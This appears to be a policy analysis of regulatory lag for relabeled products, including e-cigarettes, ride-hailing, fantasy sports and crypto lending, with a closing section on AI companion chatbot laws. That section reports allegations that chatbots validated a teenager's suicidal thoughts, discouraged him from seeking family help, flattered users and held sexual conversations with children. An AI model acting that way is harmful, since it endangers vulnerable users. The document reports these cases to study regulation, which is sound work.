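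There is good evidence that e-cigarettes help some people quit smoking. In a British trial published in 2019, researchers took 886 smokers who wanted to quit and randomly assigned them to use e-cigarettes or products such as nicotine patches and gum. After a year, 18 percent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9 percent of the others. But among those who had quit, 80 percent of the e-cigarette group were still vaping, while 9 percent of the other group still used their assigned product.

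Critics worry more about people who never smoked. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026) condemned the Glas decision. Glantz (2026), in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA’s permissive policy*, also criticizes the agency but acknowledges that overall youth tobacco use is still falling. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a flavor can help a 50-year-old smoker quit and also attract a 15-year-old who has never smoked. The FDA's public health standard requires it to compare these effects but does not specify how many new teenage users would outweigh one adult who quits.

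Britain's rules are simpler. Since 2016, a company has had to notify the medicines regulator before selling an e-cigarette and keep the nicotine at or below 20 milligrams per milliliter, but it need not prove that the product helps smokers. The Glas pods, at 50 milligrams, would be illegal there. In 2015, a British public health agency estimated that vaping was about 95 percent less harmful than smoking. Critics attacked the estimate because it relied heavily on expert judgment. The government later offered smokers free vaping kits. After youth vaping grew, Britain banned disposable e-cigarettes in June 2025.

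About 7 percent of British 11- to 17-year-olds vaped in 2025, according to one survey. That is close to the American figure, though the two surveys use different methods. Britain's rules are easier for companies to follow, so a lawful product can reach stores in months. The United States might not get the same results by copying these rules, because British officials also restricted advertising and nicotine strength before a product like Juul became popular.

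### The four dates

For e-cigarettes in the United States, the dates are:

1. **Launch:** early 2007.
2. **First official action:** 2008, when the FDA began detaining imports, or April 2009 at the latest, when it refused NJOY's shipment.
3. **First binding rule or ruling:** January 2010, when a federal court stopped the FDA from treating e-cigarettes as drugs. The first binding federal rule that restricted them took effect in August 2016.
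4. **Settled regime in most of the market:** not yet reached. Unauthorized brands remain popular, and the FDA is considering replacing its application rule.

The first two lags are about one and three years, but reassertion took nine and a half. The outcome is formally a license because the law requires authorization before sale, but for many of the products Americans buy, it has so far been closer to tolerance.

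## How long regulators took and what prompted them

Across the seven cases, officials first acted a median of a little over two years after launch. The median wait from that action to a binding rule or ruling was about five months. The cases varied widely. State regulators took only months to order Kalshi to stop selling sports contracts, while sweepstakes casinos operated for about 13 years before the first order that can be dated.

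| Product | Launch | First official action | First binding rule or ruling | Settled regime | Launch to action | Action to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports event contracts | Dec 2024 | Mar 2025 | Apr 2025 | not yet | 3 months | 1 month |
| Ride-hailing (technology label) | May 2010 | Oct 2010 | Sep 2013 | Dec 2017 | 5 months | 35 months |
| E-cigarettes | early 2007 | 2008 | Jan 2010 | not yet | about 1 year | about 2 years |
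| Crypto interest accounts | Mar 2019 | Jul 2021 | Feb 2022 | not yet | 28 months | 7 months |
| Binary options | about 2008 | May 2012 | May 2012 | Jul 2019 | about 4 years | 0 |
| Daily fantasy sports | 2009 | Oct 2015 | Mar 2016 | Mar 2022 | about 6 years | 5 months |
| Sweepstakes casinos | 2012 | Mar 2025 | May 2025 | not yet | about 13 years | 2 months |
| **Median** | | | | | **28 months** | **5 months** |

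Regulators took between three months and 13 years after a product's launch to take a first action, and between zero and almost three more years to make a rule. The median time from launch to first rule was 40 months, and four of the seven products took roughly three to four years. These figures exclude Uber's contractor label, which had lags of about five and six years, because including it would count the same company twice.

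Some of these dates are open to challenge. The rule counted for fantasy sports is Virginia's licensing law, which *Va. Gov. Signs 1st Fantasy Sports Consumer Protection Law* (Greene, 2016) described as the first to codify the games. But Kansas had already exempted the contests from its gambling laws in 2015, according to *New State Laws May Authorize More Than Just Fantasy Sports* (Law360, 2016). An exemption is also binding, so Kansas legislators may have acted before Nevada's regulators. Nevada may not have been the first state to object. *Perhaps Just a Fantasy After All* (2015), by the law firm Lewis Rice, lists Washington, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana and Arizona alongside Nevada as states that already classed the contests as illegal gambling when New York acted.

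In the fourth column, the first binding rulings on e-cigarettes and sports event contracts were court orders that protected the companies. The first federal rule to restrict e-cigarettes came eight years after the FDA began detaining them. It is arguable whether event contracts face a comparable restriction yet. If we count only restrictions, the median wait after the first action is still under a year, but the longest wait grows from three years to eight.

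In the three cases with the longest wait for a first action, a rule followed within five months. By then the industries were large, and several authorities were ready to act at about the same time. Incomplete records could also produce this pattern. If an official privately pressed a company years earlier and nobody published it, the wait for a first action was shorter than the table shows, and the time from that action to a rule was longer.

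### Choosing when to start counting

The median wait for a first action falls from 28 months to about a year if we count fantasy sports from the advertising campaign of autumn 2015, weeks before Nevada acted, and change nothing else. For sweepstakes casinos, the wait falls from 13 years to about three if we count from when the industry's revenue passed $3 billion.

The delay can be counted from launch, which measures how long customers went without protection, or from mass advertising, which measures how quickly officials responded once the product was hard to miss. The later date is often fairer to regulators, because some of the delay is deliberate. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, explains that regulators hold back to avoid stifling a new product and to avoid wasting effort on one that soon disappears. But by the time the risks are clear, the product may be too widespread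 to control easily, a problem Margan calls the dilemma of control. Some regulators act early. UberCab served only one city when it received its first cease-and-desist letters.

Sources can also disagree about what the product is. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation* dates app-based ride services from 2012, two years after UberCab's trial launch. The institute may have meant rides in drivers' own cars, which came later than Uber's limousines. If the industry began in 2012, UberCab received its letters before the industry existed, and California's rules took about a year instead of more than three.

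The end date usually matters less for ride-hailing. Colorado passed the first state law in June 2014, and Texas A&M Transportation Institute counted 48 states with some form of legislation by June 2017. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Transportation Network Companies (18-17)* (2018) found frameworks in all 50 states by November 2018. An analyst who ignored Europe could therefore treat the rules as settled about six months earlier than the table does.

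For fantasy sports, the choice of which decision to count could move the date by several years. *New York Court of Appeals Rules That Interactive Fantasy Sports Contests*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, calls New York the largest market in the country, which is a good reason to use the 2022 ruling by the state's highest court.

### Including the products that have not settled

Only three of the seven products have reached a settled regime, after about 7.6, 11 and 13 years. The median of 11 years leaves out the four products whose status is still in dispute, three of which have already been in dispute for longer than ride-hailing was. A median of completed cases measures something different from an estimate that includes incomplete ones. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026) makes the same distinction for online discussions about AI agents, some of which end without anyone raising verification.

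The Kaplan-Meier estimate is the standard way to include censored cases. It counts each product for as long as we have observed it. Whenever one settles, we multiply the share still unsettled by the fraction of the remaining products that did not settle at that point.

As of December 2026, sports event contracts have been on sale for two years, crypto interest accounts and their successors for 7.75, sweepstakes casinos for at least 14, and e-cigarettes for almost 20. The calculation goes as follows:

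| Years since launch | Product that settled | Products still under observation | Estimated share unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | Ride-hailing | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 11 | Binary options | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 13 | Daily fantasy sports | 3 | 63% × 2/3 = 42% |

Event contracts leave the calculation after two years, before any product had settled, so they do not change the result. This is appropriate, because we can infer almost nothing about whether a dispute will last ten years from the fact that it has lasted two. Crypto lending leaves just after ride-hailing settles, so the number of products under observation falls from six to four.

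The estimated median is 13 years, the point at which the unsettled share first drops to half or below. That is two years longer than the median of the completed cases. The method assumes that products still in dispute are otherwise like the rest. If they are still in dispute because they are harder to classify, 13 years is too short.

These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only seven cases. A standard formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 77 percent for the share of cases still unsettled after 13 years. The 95 percent interval for the median time to settlement starts at 7.6 years and has no upper limit.

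The estimate for first actions is more complete, since every product has had one, but it is hardly more precise. Suppose the seven were a random sample. The true median would lie outside their range only if all seven fell on the same side of it, and the chance of that is:

2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent.

We can therefore be about 98 percent confident that the true median lies between three months and 13 years. Leaving out the fastest and slowest cases narrows the range to between five months and six years, but lowers the confidence to 87.5 percent. The real uncertainty is wider because the cases are not independent: states copied one another, and Kalshi's opponents had already fought fantasy sports.

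### What prompted officials to act

Regulators have a reputation for waiting until a scandal or a disaster forces them to act. Six events of this kind appear in the seven cases, but they mostly preceded later rules and not the first official action:

| Trigger | First official action | Binding rules, first or later |
|---|---|---|
| Press investigation | none | Binary options (Israel's 2017 ban) |
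| Insider scandal | Daily fantasy sports, in part | none directly |
| Harm to minors | none | E-cigarettes (restrictions from 2019) |
| Insolvency | none | none |
| Complaints by licensed rivals | none documented | Sweepstakes casinos (California's ban); ride-hailing (the EU ruling) |
| Lost tax | none documented | Sweepstakes casinos, in part |

Fantasy sports is the only case in which one of these triggers came before the first action. *Attorney General Orders FanDuel, DraftKings, Out of New York* (Breslow, 2015) reported that Nevada issued its notice nine days after New York's attorney general opened his insider-trading inquiry. But Nevada's own study predated the scandal. The scandal had a clearer effect in New York, where the inquiry led to the cease-and-desist orders. The industry was also booming. FanDuel and DraftKings had just had their best weekend ever, with $43.6 million in entry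 fees, and almost a dozen states were considering legislation.

Most of the other first actions look like routine enforcement. Officials noticed that a product resembled something they already licensed and that the company lacked a license. UberCab had no carrier permit, e-cigarettes had no drug approval, and BlockFi had not registered its accounts. Cyprus's ruling on binary options addressed how to classify them.

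Companies prompted three of the seven first binding rules. Kalshi and the e-cigarette importers sued and won court orders, and Law360 reported that Virginia's fantasy sports law was based on a model bill the industry had drafted. How quickly a first rule arrives therefore depends partly on how soon companies want one. A company has good reason to seek a rule quickly if it expects to win, but not if it profits from ambiguity.

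California's ride-hailing rules had a different origin. CPUC (2012) said the November 2012 fines on Lyft, SideCar and Uber were for public safety violations, and CPUC (2013) said the new rules would ensure "that public safety is not compromised". Any transport regulator would give that reason, so it is weak evidence of why the commission acted. The arrival of drivers using their own cars probably mattered more, because the existing permits did not fit those drivers.

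The evidence is weakest for insolvency as a trigger for regulatory action, because the first action and the first binding ruling on crypto lending both came before any large lender failed.

The tally probably understates the influence of licensed rivals. A taxi company or casino can complain to a regulator by telephone without leaving a public record, and at least one commentator suspected in 2010 that officials were protecting taxis from UberCab. Rivals' involvement becomes public when they sponsor a bill or bring a lawsuit, as a California tribe and Barcelona's taxi drivers did. Still, six of the seven cases needed no scandal to prompt official action, so a relabeled product should not be assumed safe until one breaks.

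### Earlier attempts to measure lag

Few people have tried to measure how long governments take to respond to new technology. One set of informal notes from June 2013 covered computer hacking, self-driving cars and high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Its author concluded that governments respond on roughly the timescale of political cycles, and that AI could therefore advance for five years or more without meaningful political control.

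The hacking example has the longest lag. Enthusiasts learned in the mid-1960s how to make free telephone calls by imitating the network's control tones, but Congress did not pass its main computer crime statute until 1986, and serious enforcement began only around 1990. For high-frequency trading, the lag depends on the starting date. The practice became possible in 1998, grew rapidly from 2005, and became controversial after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed. On June 10, the SEC published rules that paused trading in a stock after a sudden price move, which makes the lag 12 years, five years or five weeks. According to the notes, the SEC's early rules had done little, and by that standard regulators had not yet responded.

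In the notes, the delay for self-driving cars is six years, from the first successful desert race in 2005 to Nevada's law of 2011. But Google had asked Nevada for that law, so officials were granting permission rather than catching up with a product already on sale. The author distinguished the two situations, calling the wait for permission "regulatory delay", but included examples of both. The author also had no fixed rule for choosing the technologies or their dates, and memorable disputes are likely to be the slow ones.

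A more systematic analysis, covering 2017 to the end of 2025, followed six AI milestones in the United States, the EU, Britain and China. For each, its author recorded when the capability appeared, when a government first recognized it, and when a binding rule took effect. Cases without a rule counted as censored. The most striking comparison concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022:

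- Italy's privacy regulator restricted it after about 120 days, using existing data protection law.
- China's rules on generative AI took effect after 258 days.
- The US president signed an executive order on AI after 334 days.
- EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act after 373 days.

These four events differ in kind. Italy's order was an official action against one company, while China's measures were general rules. The EU date marks a political agreement, and the act's obligations for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, 976 days after ChatGPT's release. The EU had proposed the act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT existed. The time between Italy's first action and the date the EU's rules applied mostly reflects the difference between acting against one company and putting a statute into effect.

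The figures are also less reliable than they appear. The analysis gives China a median lag of 10.2 months in one calculation and 31 months in another that groups the milestones differently. It puts China's draft rules at roughly 170 days after ChatGPT's release, but the government published them on April 11, 2023, 132 days after the release. It also makes AI regulation seem fast by comparing it with aviation, where 23 years passed between the Wright brothers' first flight and the first federal law. That flight was not a commercial service, and counting from the first scheduled airline service, in 1914, gives 12 years.

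Its main finding, that governments respond sooner when they can use existing law, is more persuasive. New Jersey needed no new statute to act against BlockFi, whereas the FDA had to write a rule before it could regulate e-cigarettes as tobacco. But existing law does not guarantee a fast response. States could have used their gambling laws against sweepstakes casinos years before they did.

In the analysis, AI-related regulatory events also rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month after ChatGPT's launch, without a major disaster to explain the increase. Statistical tests could not establish whether public attention caused the rise. In the seven cases, too, growth and publicity often came shortly before official action, and their effects are equally hard to separate.

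### Four products chosen without regard to their ending

Dietary supplements, loot boxes, earned-wage advances and hemp-derived THC offer a partial check on the selection bias in the original seven cases. In each, companies sold something that closely resembled a regulated product, and the resemblance is clear without knowing how the dispute ended. The dates below are approximate and run to the end of 2025.

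Dietary supplements are the clearest case of a label keeping products out of stricter regulation. Companies sell pills that are meant to affect the body, but the law treats them as a kind of food. The FDA tried to regulate high-dose vitamins as drugs in 1973, and Congress stopped it in 1976. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 confirmed that companies don't have to prove a supplement safe and effective before selling it. Vitamin pills are older than modern drug law, so they have no sensible launch date from which to measure how long regulators took.

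Loot boxes are packages of random virtual items that video game players can buy. They became common in Western games from about 2009. In April 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator found that paid loot boxes in several popular games were illegal gambling. Few other governments followed. Britain decided in 2022 not to extend its gambling law to loot boxes, and most players can still buy them.

Earned-wage advances let workers draw pay before payday, often for a fee or a "tip", and the companies offering them say they are not loans. EarnIn launched in 2014, New York led a multistate investigation of the industry in 2019, and Nevada passed the first state licensing law in 2023. Federal officials have since changed position more than once on whether the advances are credit.

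In December 2018 Congress legalized hemp, defining it by its content of one form of THC, delta-9. Sellers responded with intoxicating hemp products based on other forms of THC, and these products spread widely from about 2020. Several states banned them in 2021. In November 2025 Congress passed a narrower definition of hemp, giving sellers a year's notice.

Regulators therefore took about nine years to first act on loot boxes, five on earned-wage advances and one on hemp products. Adding these three cases to the original seven raises the median wait from 28 months to a little over three years.

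They have a larger effect on the time to a settled regime. If we treat all three as unsettled at the end of 2025, the share of products still unsettled after 13 years becomes:

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 = 55 percent.

The original estimate was 42 percent. In the expanded set, the share no longer falls to half, so there is no estimated median. Supplements would strengthen this result if they could be included, because Congress took decades to settle their status and then did so largely on the sellers' terms.

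These four products are a better test than the original seven, but they are not a random sample either, because each became controversial enough to be known outside its industry. The sample still leaves out products that kept a convenient label without any official objecting, so even the longer estimates probably understate how long regulators take.

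## Which features went with bans, licenses and tolerance

Of the seven products, three have so far been licensed (daily fantasy sports, ride-hailing and e-cigarettes), three have been banned (binary options, sweepstakes casinos and crypto interest accounts), and sports event contracts are still in dispute. Customers campaigned for all three licensed products but for none of the banned ones. Six cases are too few to rule out chance, but a theory from 2016 gives a reason to expect this pattern.

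### Businesses that plan to change the law

Pollman and Barry define regulatory entrepreneurship as a strategy in which a company enters a business knowing that the law is unclear or hostile and makes changing the law part of its business plan. Regulatory arbitrage, by contrast, exploits the law as it stands, and ordinary lobbying usually protects a business that is already legal. Carmakers have long lobbied against fuel-efficiency rules, for example, but they did not found their companies on a plan to repeal them. Tesla planned from the start to sell cars directly to customers, which many states prohibited to protect car dealers. A regulator's credible promise not to enforce a statute is just as useful to such a company as changing it.

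These companies typically launch without permission, arguing that lawmakers never had their technology in mind. They then try to grow too big to ban. Uber once cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 percent and paid its drivers the difference, which attracted customers who would object to losing the service. If officials act anyway, the company mobilizes those customers. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, Uber sent its riders the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him within days. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers.

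Pollman and Barry expect the strategy to work best for a product that can add users quickly, gives the company frequent contact with them, and appeals to both rich and poor. They cite research showing that US policy is most likely to change when high earners want it to, while users who need the money are more sympathetic as public representatives. Startups also have less to lose than established companies.

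The law matters as much as the product. Executives will risk a corporate fine more readily than prison, and payment companies have been cautious in states where unlicensed money transfer is a felony. State and local rules are easier to change than national ones, because a company can choose where to fight and can survive some defeats. National law occasionally changes fast. Federal Express began lobbying hard to deregulate air cargo in 1976 and succeeded a year later, but only after its largest competitor switched sides.

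Popularity is much less useful in court. The music-sharing service Napster had a large and growing user base when the record industry sued it under federal copyright law, but it still went bankrupt. Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* concludes that relying on popularity works only when an elected government enforces the rules, because private competitors who can sue have no reason to care what voters think. The public support must also be real, and Kang cites e-scooters as an industry where the strategy failed.

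Pollman gives several reasons why companies do not exploit legal gaps even more often. Laws come in bundles, so a company that moves somewhere with a convenient rule may have to give up investors or skilled workers. Some businesses conflict with the law almost everywhere, and no choice of category will help them. Companies can also lose their "social license", the public's willingness to tolerate them.

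Uber used a tool called Greyball, revealed in 2017, to show a fake version of its app to officials investigating it. London's transport authority cited the tool that September when it refused to renew Uber's license. A popular company's political victory can also be temporary. New York dropped a proposed cap on Uber's growth in 2015 but imposed one in 2018, along with a minimum wage that raised drivers' pay by about 23 percent on average.

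### Which US states legalized ride-hailing

Ride-hailing offers the best statistical evidence, because every state faced the same two companies at about the same time. *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids* (Deerfield and Elert, 2022) measured how long each state took to legalize the service after it launched there. States with greater regulatory freedom legalized it sooner, which suggests that a government's general attitude to regulation matters as well as the product.

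Wen, Walker and Yue (2025), in *By the People and for the People*, followed the 50 US states from 2012 to 2019 (400 state-years). They recorded whether Uber or Lyft had asked users to petition the state government, and what share of the state's lobbyists the companies employed. They also counted how many of four strict safety rules each state adopted: higher insurance, fingerprint checks, commercial licenses and annual vehicle inspections.

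| | Chance of legalization | Number of strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked users to petition the state | more than 4 times as high | over 75 percent higher |
| Companies lobbied more (by one standard deviation) | almost 50 percent higher | 20 percent lower |

Campaigns by Uber users were associated with legalization on stricter terms, and lobbying with legalization on easier terms. Users wanted the service to be both legal and safe. Their campaigns were linked to stricter terms only where they could write their own messages to lawmakers, so some may have asked for protections that Uber opposed. Uber's petition campaigns peaked in 2015 and then declined sharply, but the company kept hiring lobbyists.

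Wen and colleagues do not claim that the campaigns caused these results. Uber chose where to run them, and may have chosen states where it expected to win. The 400 observations also include years after a state had legalized the service, so the estimates may partly reflect which states had a law and not just how soon they passed it. The number of signatures had no clear relationship with either outcome. This weakens the idea that legislators respond to the size of a campaign, although the available signature counts were incomplete. Protests and lobbying by taxi companies had no clear relationship with legalization either.

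### Seven features, defined and coded

The theory and the case histories suggest seven features that might predict an outcome. Two people can code them alike only if the definitions refer to things they can look up:

| Feature | Code "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Fitting statute | at launch, officials could apply an existing law that fit what the product did, without waiting for a new statute or general rule |
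| Licensed rivals | companies that needed a license or paid special taxes sold a close substitute in most of the market |
| Identifiable victims | someone had published a count of people the product had allegedly harmed (write "minors" if most were under 18) |
| Campaigning users | thousands of customers signed petitions, wrote to officials or rallied for the product |
| Public benefit | the product met a practical or health need, so a ban would cost the public more than entertainment or a chance of profit |
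| Friendly higher government | a higher level of government sided with the companies against the officials who objected |
| Separable harm | officials named a harmful part that companies could fix or drop while still selling the rest |

For products with a settled outcome, only evidence from before that outcome counts. The seven cases then look like this:

| Product | Fitting statute | Licensed rivals | Identifiable victims | Campaigning users | Public benefit | Friendly higher government | Separable harm | Outcome |
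|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy sports | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | license |
| Ride-hailing (technology label) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | license |
| E-cigarettes | no | yes | minors | yes | yes | no | yes | license, weakly enforced |
| Binary options | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | ban |
| Sweepstakes casinos | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | ban so far |
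| Crypto interest accounts | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | ban in effect |
| Sports event contracts | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | open |

Some of these codes are debatable. Fantasy sports gets a "no" for licensed rivals because sports betting was illegal in most states in 2015. E-cigarettes get a "yes" for campaigning users because vapers rallied in Washington in November 2019 against a planned flavor ban. Crypto accounts get a "yes" for separable harm because the SEC invited BlockFi to register a replacement product, and registering it would have meant disclosing the risks.

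Sweepstakes casinos are the hardest to code for separable harm. They are coded "no" because customers pay for the chance to win cash, but a second reader could point out that some casino apps make money from play chips alone.

### Predicting fantasy sports from the other cases

In a leave-one-out test, we hide the outcome of one case, look for a rule that fits the others, and check whether it predicts the hidden outcome. If we hide the outcome for fantasy sports, the rule has to come from the other five products with known outcomes, since event contracts have no outcome yet.

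Two features, campaigning users and a public benefit, each fit the outcomes for the five products other than fantasy sports. Ride-hailing and e-cigarettes had both features, and the three banned products had neither. Fantasy sports had campaigning users, which predicts a license, but no clear public benefit, which predicts a ban. It was licensed, so only the rule based on users predicted the outcome correctly. A forecaster who knew only the other five outcomes would have had no way to choose between the two rules.

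Hiding crypto lending causes a similar problem, because two features fit the other five cases. The campaigning users feature correctly predicts a ban, while separable harm wrongly predicts a license. When we hide any of the other four products, campaigning users is the only feature that fits the remaining cases, and it predicts the hidden outcome correctly. It therefore predicts all six outcomes correctly, although in two of the six tests the remaining cases would not have singled it out.

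The same rule predicts a ban on sports event contracts, but that prediction will probably be wrong. Federal courts are deciding the dispute over them, and if Kalshi loses, most states could still license it as a sportsbook.

### Objections to the coding

With seven features and so few cases, something was likely to fit. If we coded a feature by tossing a coin, the chance that it would separate the three licenses from the three bans perfectly, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. With seven such features, the chance that at least one would do so is:

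1 − (31/32)⁷ = 20 percent.

The best reply is that Pollman and Barry emphasized campaigning users in early 2016, before four of the six outcomes had occurred. They developed the theory partly from Uber and DraftKings, so ride-hailing and fantasy sports cannot test it. The presence or absence of campaigning users correctly predicts the other four outcomes, and coin flips would match all four one time in 16. This mildly supports the theory but is far from proof.

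Coding the features after the outcomes were known is a more serious problem. Someone who knows that a product survived will look harder for a campaign that saved it, and failed campaigns leave fewer records. If thousands of VGW's customers wrote to legislators and nobody reported it, that case no longer supports the rule. A fair test would give two people only documents from before each outcome, have them code the features separately, and measure how often they agreed. They would probably agree more often on petition counts than on public benefit or separable harm.

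The cases are also mostly American, though there is some evidence that popularity matters elsewhere. According to ASU News' *Uber a 'shared shock' around the world that created a perfect experiment* (2017), the political scientist Kathleen Thelen compared responses to Uber in three countries and found little difference between the main parties in any of them. She also thought that a product this popular with consumers was very difficult to roll back. But Uber may be unusual. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter) found that the politics of regulating it in the United States did not fit existing models of regulation. Campaigns probably also achieve less in a country with one national regulator, where a company cannot make up for a defeat by winning in a neighboring jurisdiction.

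Some companies appear in more than one case. FanDuel and DraftKings moved from fantasy sports to sportsbooks, and Nadex sold both binary options and sports contracts. Shared companies and regulators cannot explain the whole pattern, since many states licensed fantasy sports but banned sweepstakes casinos.

### Which features survive

Campaigning by users remains the best predictor of a license when elected officials decide. The absence of a campaign predicts less. Players did not organize to defend loot boxes, for example, yet most governments left them alone. None of the seven main cases ended in settled tolerance, so the table cannot show which features go with it. The loot box case suggests that a product can also avoid a ban because nobody with influence strongly wants it banned.

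Separable harm is worth keeping as a feature because in 2018 ESMA restricted contracts for difference but banned binary options, a comparison that does not depend on the table. Retail customers lost money on both products, so ESMA probably treated them differently because of whether milder rules could work. Crypto lending is a partial exception, since BlockFi failed before it could use the license it was offered.

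Public benefit is useful in one direction. Both products that had it stayed legal, but fantasy sports got licenses without it.

Support from a higher level of government clearly helps a company while it lasts. Using it to predict the outcome is almost circular, because a government that overrules the objectors has already decided much of that outcome. A government can also change sides, as the CFTC did on event contracts.

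Having a statute that fit the product and having licensed rivals do not help predict the outcome, because each feature was present in six of the seven products. This is largely because of how the cases were chosen, since a product counts as relabeled only if it resembles something the law already covers.

Regulators banned products with identifiable victims in some cases and licensed them in others. Having identifiable victims seems to affect the terms of a license more than whether companies get one. Ride-hailing companies had to insure passengers and check drivers' records, and e-cigarette companies faced limits on flavors. E-cigarettes were the only product whose victims were mostly minors, so it is impossible to tell from these cases whether harm to children makes a ban more likely.

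## AI companion chatbots and the laws written for them

Apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi let a user create a character, choose its looks and personality, and talk with it for months as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. Many users value company that is always available and never judges them. Roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11 percent use them daily, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

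A companion chatbot is a less obvious case of relabeling than a sweepstakes casino, because friendship doesn't require a license. Much of the dispute is about what Biber and colleagues call a gap in the rules. But a friendly conversation can turn into counseling, or into sexual talk with a child, and the law restricts both when a human does them.

### Entertainment, wellness or general assistant

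Character.AI presents its chatbots as fictional characters. This entertainment label distances the company from licensing rules for counselors. It also supports the argument that the First Amendment protects the chatbots' output as speech. That argument could defeat a lawsuit that treats the app as a defective product.

Other companies sell emotional support as wellness. In the United States, treating a mental illness generally requires a professional license, and software sold as a treatment can count as a medical device that needs FDA review. These companies promise comfort instead of treatment to avoid both requirements, although states have begun passing separate laws on AI therapy.

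OpenAI and Google market ChatGPT and Gemini as general assistants, so they can say that companionship is incidental. The Assembly committee disagrees, pointing out that many general assistants use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter their users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said ChatGPT can "act like a friend". The assistant label had little legal value until states began regulating companions, but it could now keep the most widely used chatbots outside the new laws.

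### From Italy's order to the first state laws

Italy's data protection authority acted first. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check their ages. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025. No Italian law dealt with companion chatbots, so the authority relied on privacy law.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company that October. In May 2025 a federal judge rejected the company's First Amendment defense and let the case continue as a product liability claim. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 later that year. It and Google settled several such lawsuits in January 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.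 Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the ruling in the Setzer case.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help. Their case made it harder to treat companionship as a problem only with specialist companion apps.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children. Such orders do not accuse a company of breaking the law. State officials have been more confrontational. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the leading chatbot companies about reports that chatbots had sexual conversations with children and encouraged self-harm. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on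 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October 2026.

New York enacted the first law on AI companions in May 2025, and it took effect that November. California's SB 243 followed in October and took effect on January 1, 2026. Hours after signing it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). That bill would have kept companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual talk. Newsom said it could amount to a total ban for minors.

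Italy took the first official action, which looks like routine enforcement, as in most of the seven earlier cases. It came more than a year before the first American lawsuit over a teenager's death. The deaths had more influence on the statutes than on this first action.

### What the twelve laws require

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with laws on AI companion chatbots by September 1, 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The twelve states have about 30 percent of the US population.

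| | Usual rule | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A chatbot with humanlike features that can sustain a relationship | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation |
| Disclosure | Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI | Washington also requires companies to stop bots from claiming to be human |
| Minors | Companies must take reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulation and emotional dependence | Rhode Island's law and New York's 2025 law have no such duties; Connecticut forbids offering minors a bot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
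| Crisis protocol | Companies must detect talk of suicide and refer the user to help | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps if the user remains in crisis |

Most of these laws protect a minor only if the company knows, or has reason to know, the user's age. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages. Enforcement methods also vary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets an injured user sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

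California and New York have since gone further. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. It requires a company that admits children to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it, publish a safety policy, submit to independent audits, and turn off the chatbot's long-term memory for children by default. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law also limits how long minors can chat, and that OpenAI supported it. Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027.

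New York's law, signed on October 28, forbids twelve kinds of chatbot behavior with users under 18 starting on January 1, 2027. They include suggesting that the chatbot is human, implying a personal relationship with the child, presenting output as the chatbot's own opinion, and flattering the child, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. The attorney general can seek damages, the deletion of data or the shutdown of the chatbot. Unlike California, which mostly regulates how a company manages risk, New York regulates what the chatbot outputs. New York's approach is easier for a parent to understand but probably harder to defend in court.

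Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules on August 11. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect that largely the same methods of estimating age will satisfy both Colorado and California. That would make companies more likely to build one system and use it nationwide.

The EU has no law specific to AI companions. Its AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and bans some kinds of manipulation. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement in the spring to simplify parts of the act before most of its provisions took effect in August. In December 2025, by contrast, China's internet regulator proposed rules specifically for humanlike AI services, including reminders to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

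### Where the next relabeling would occur

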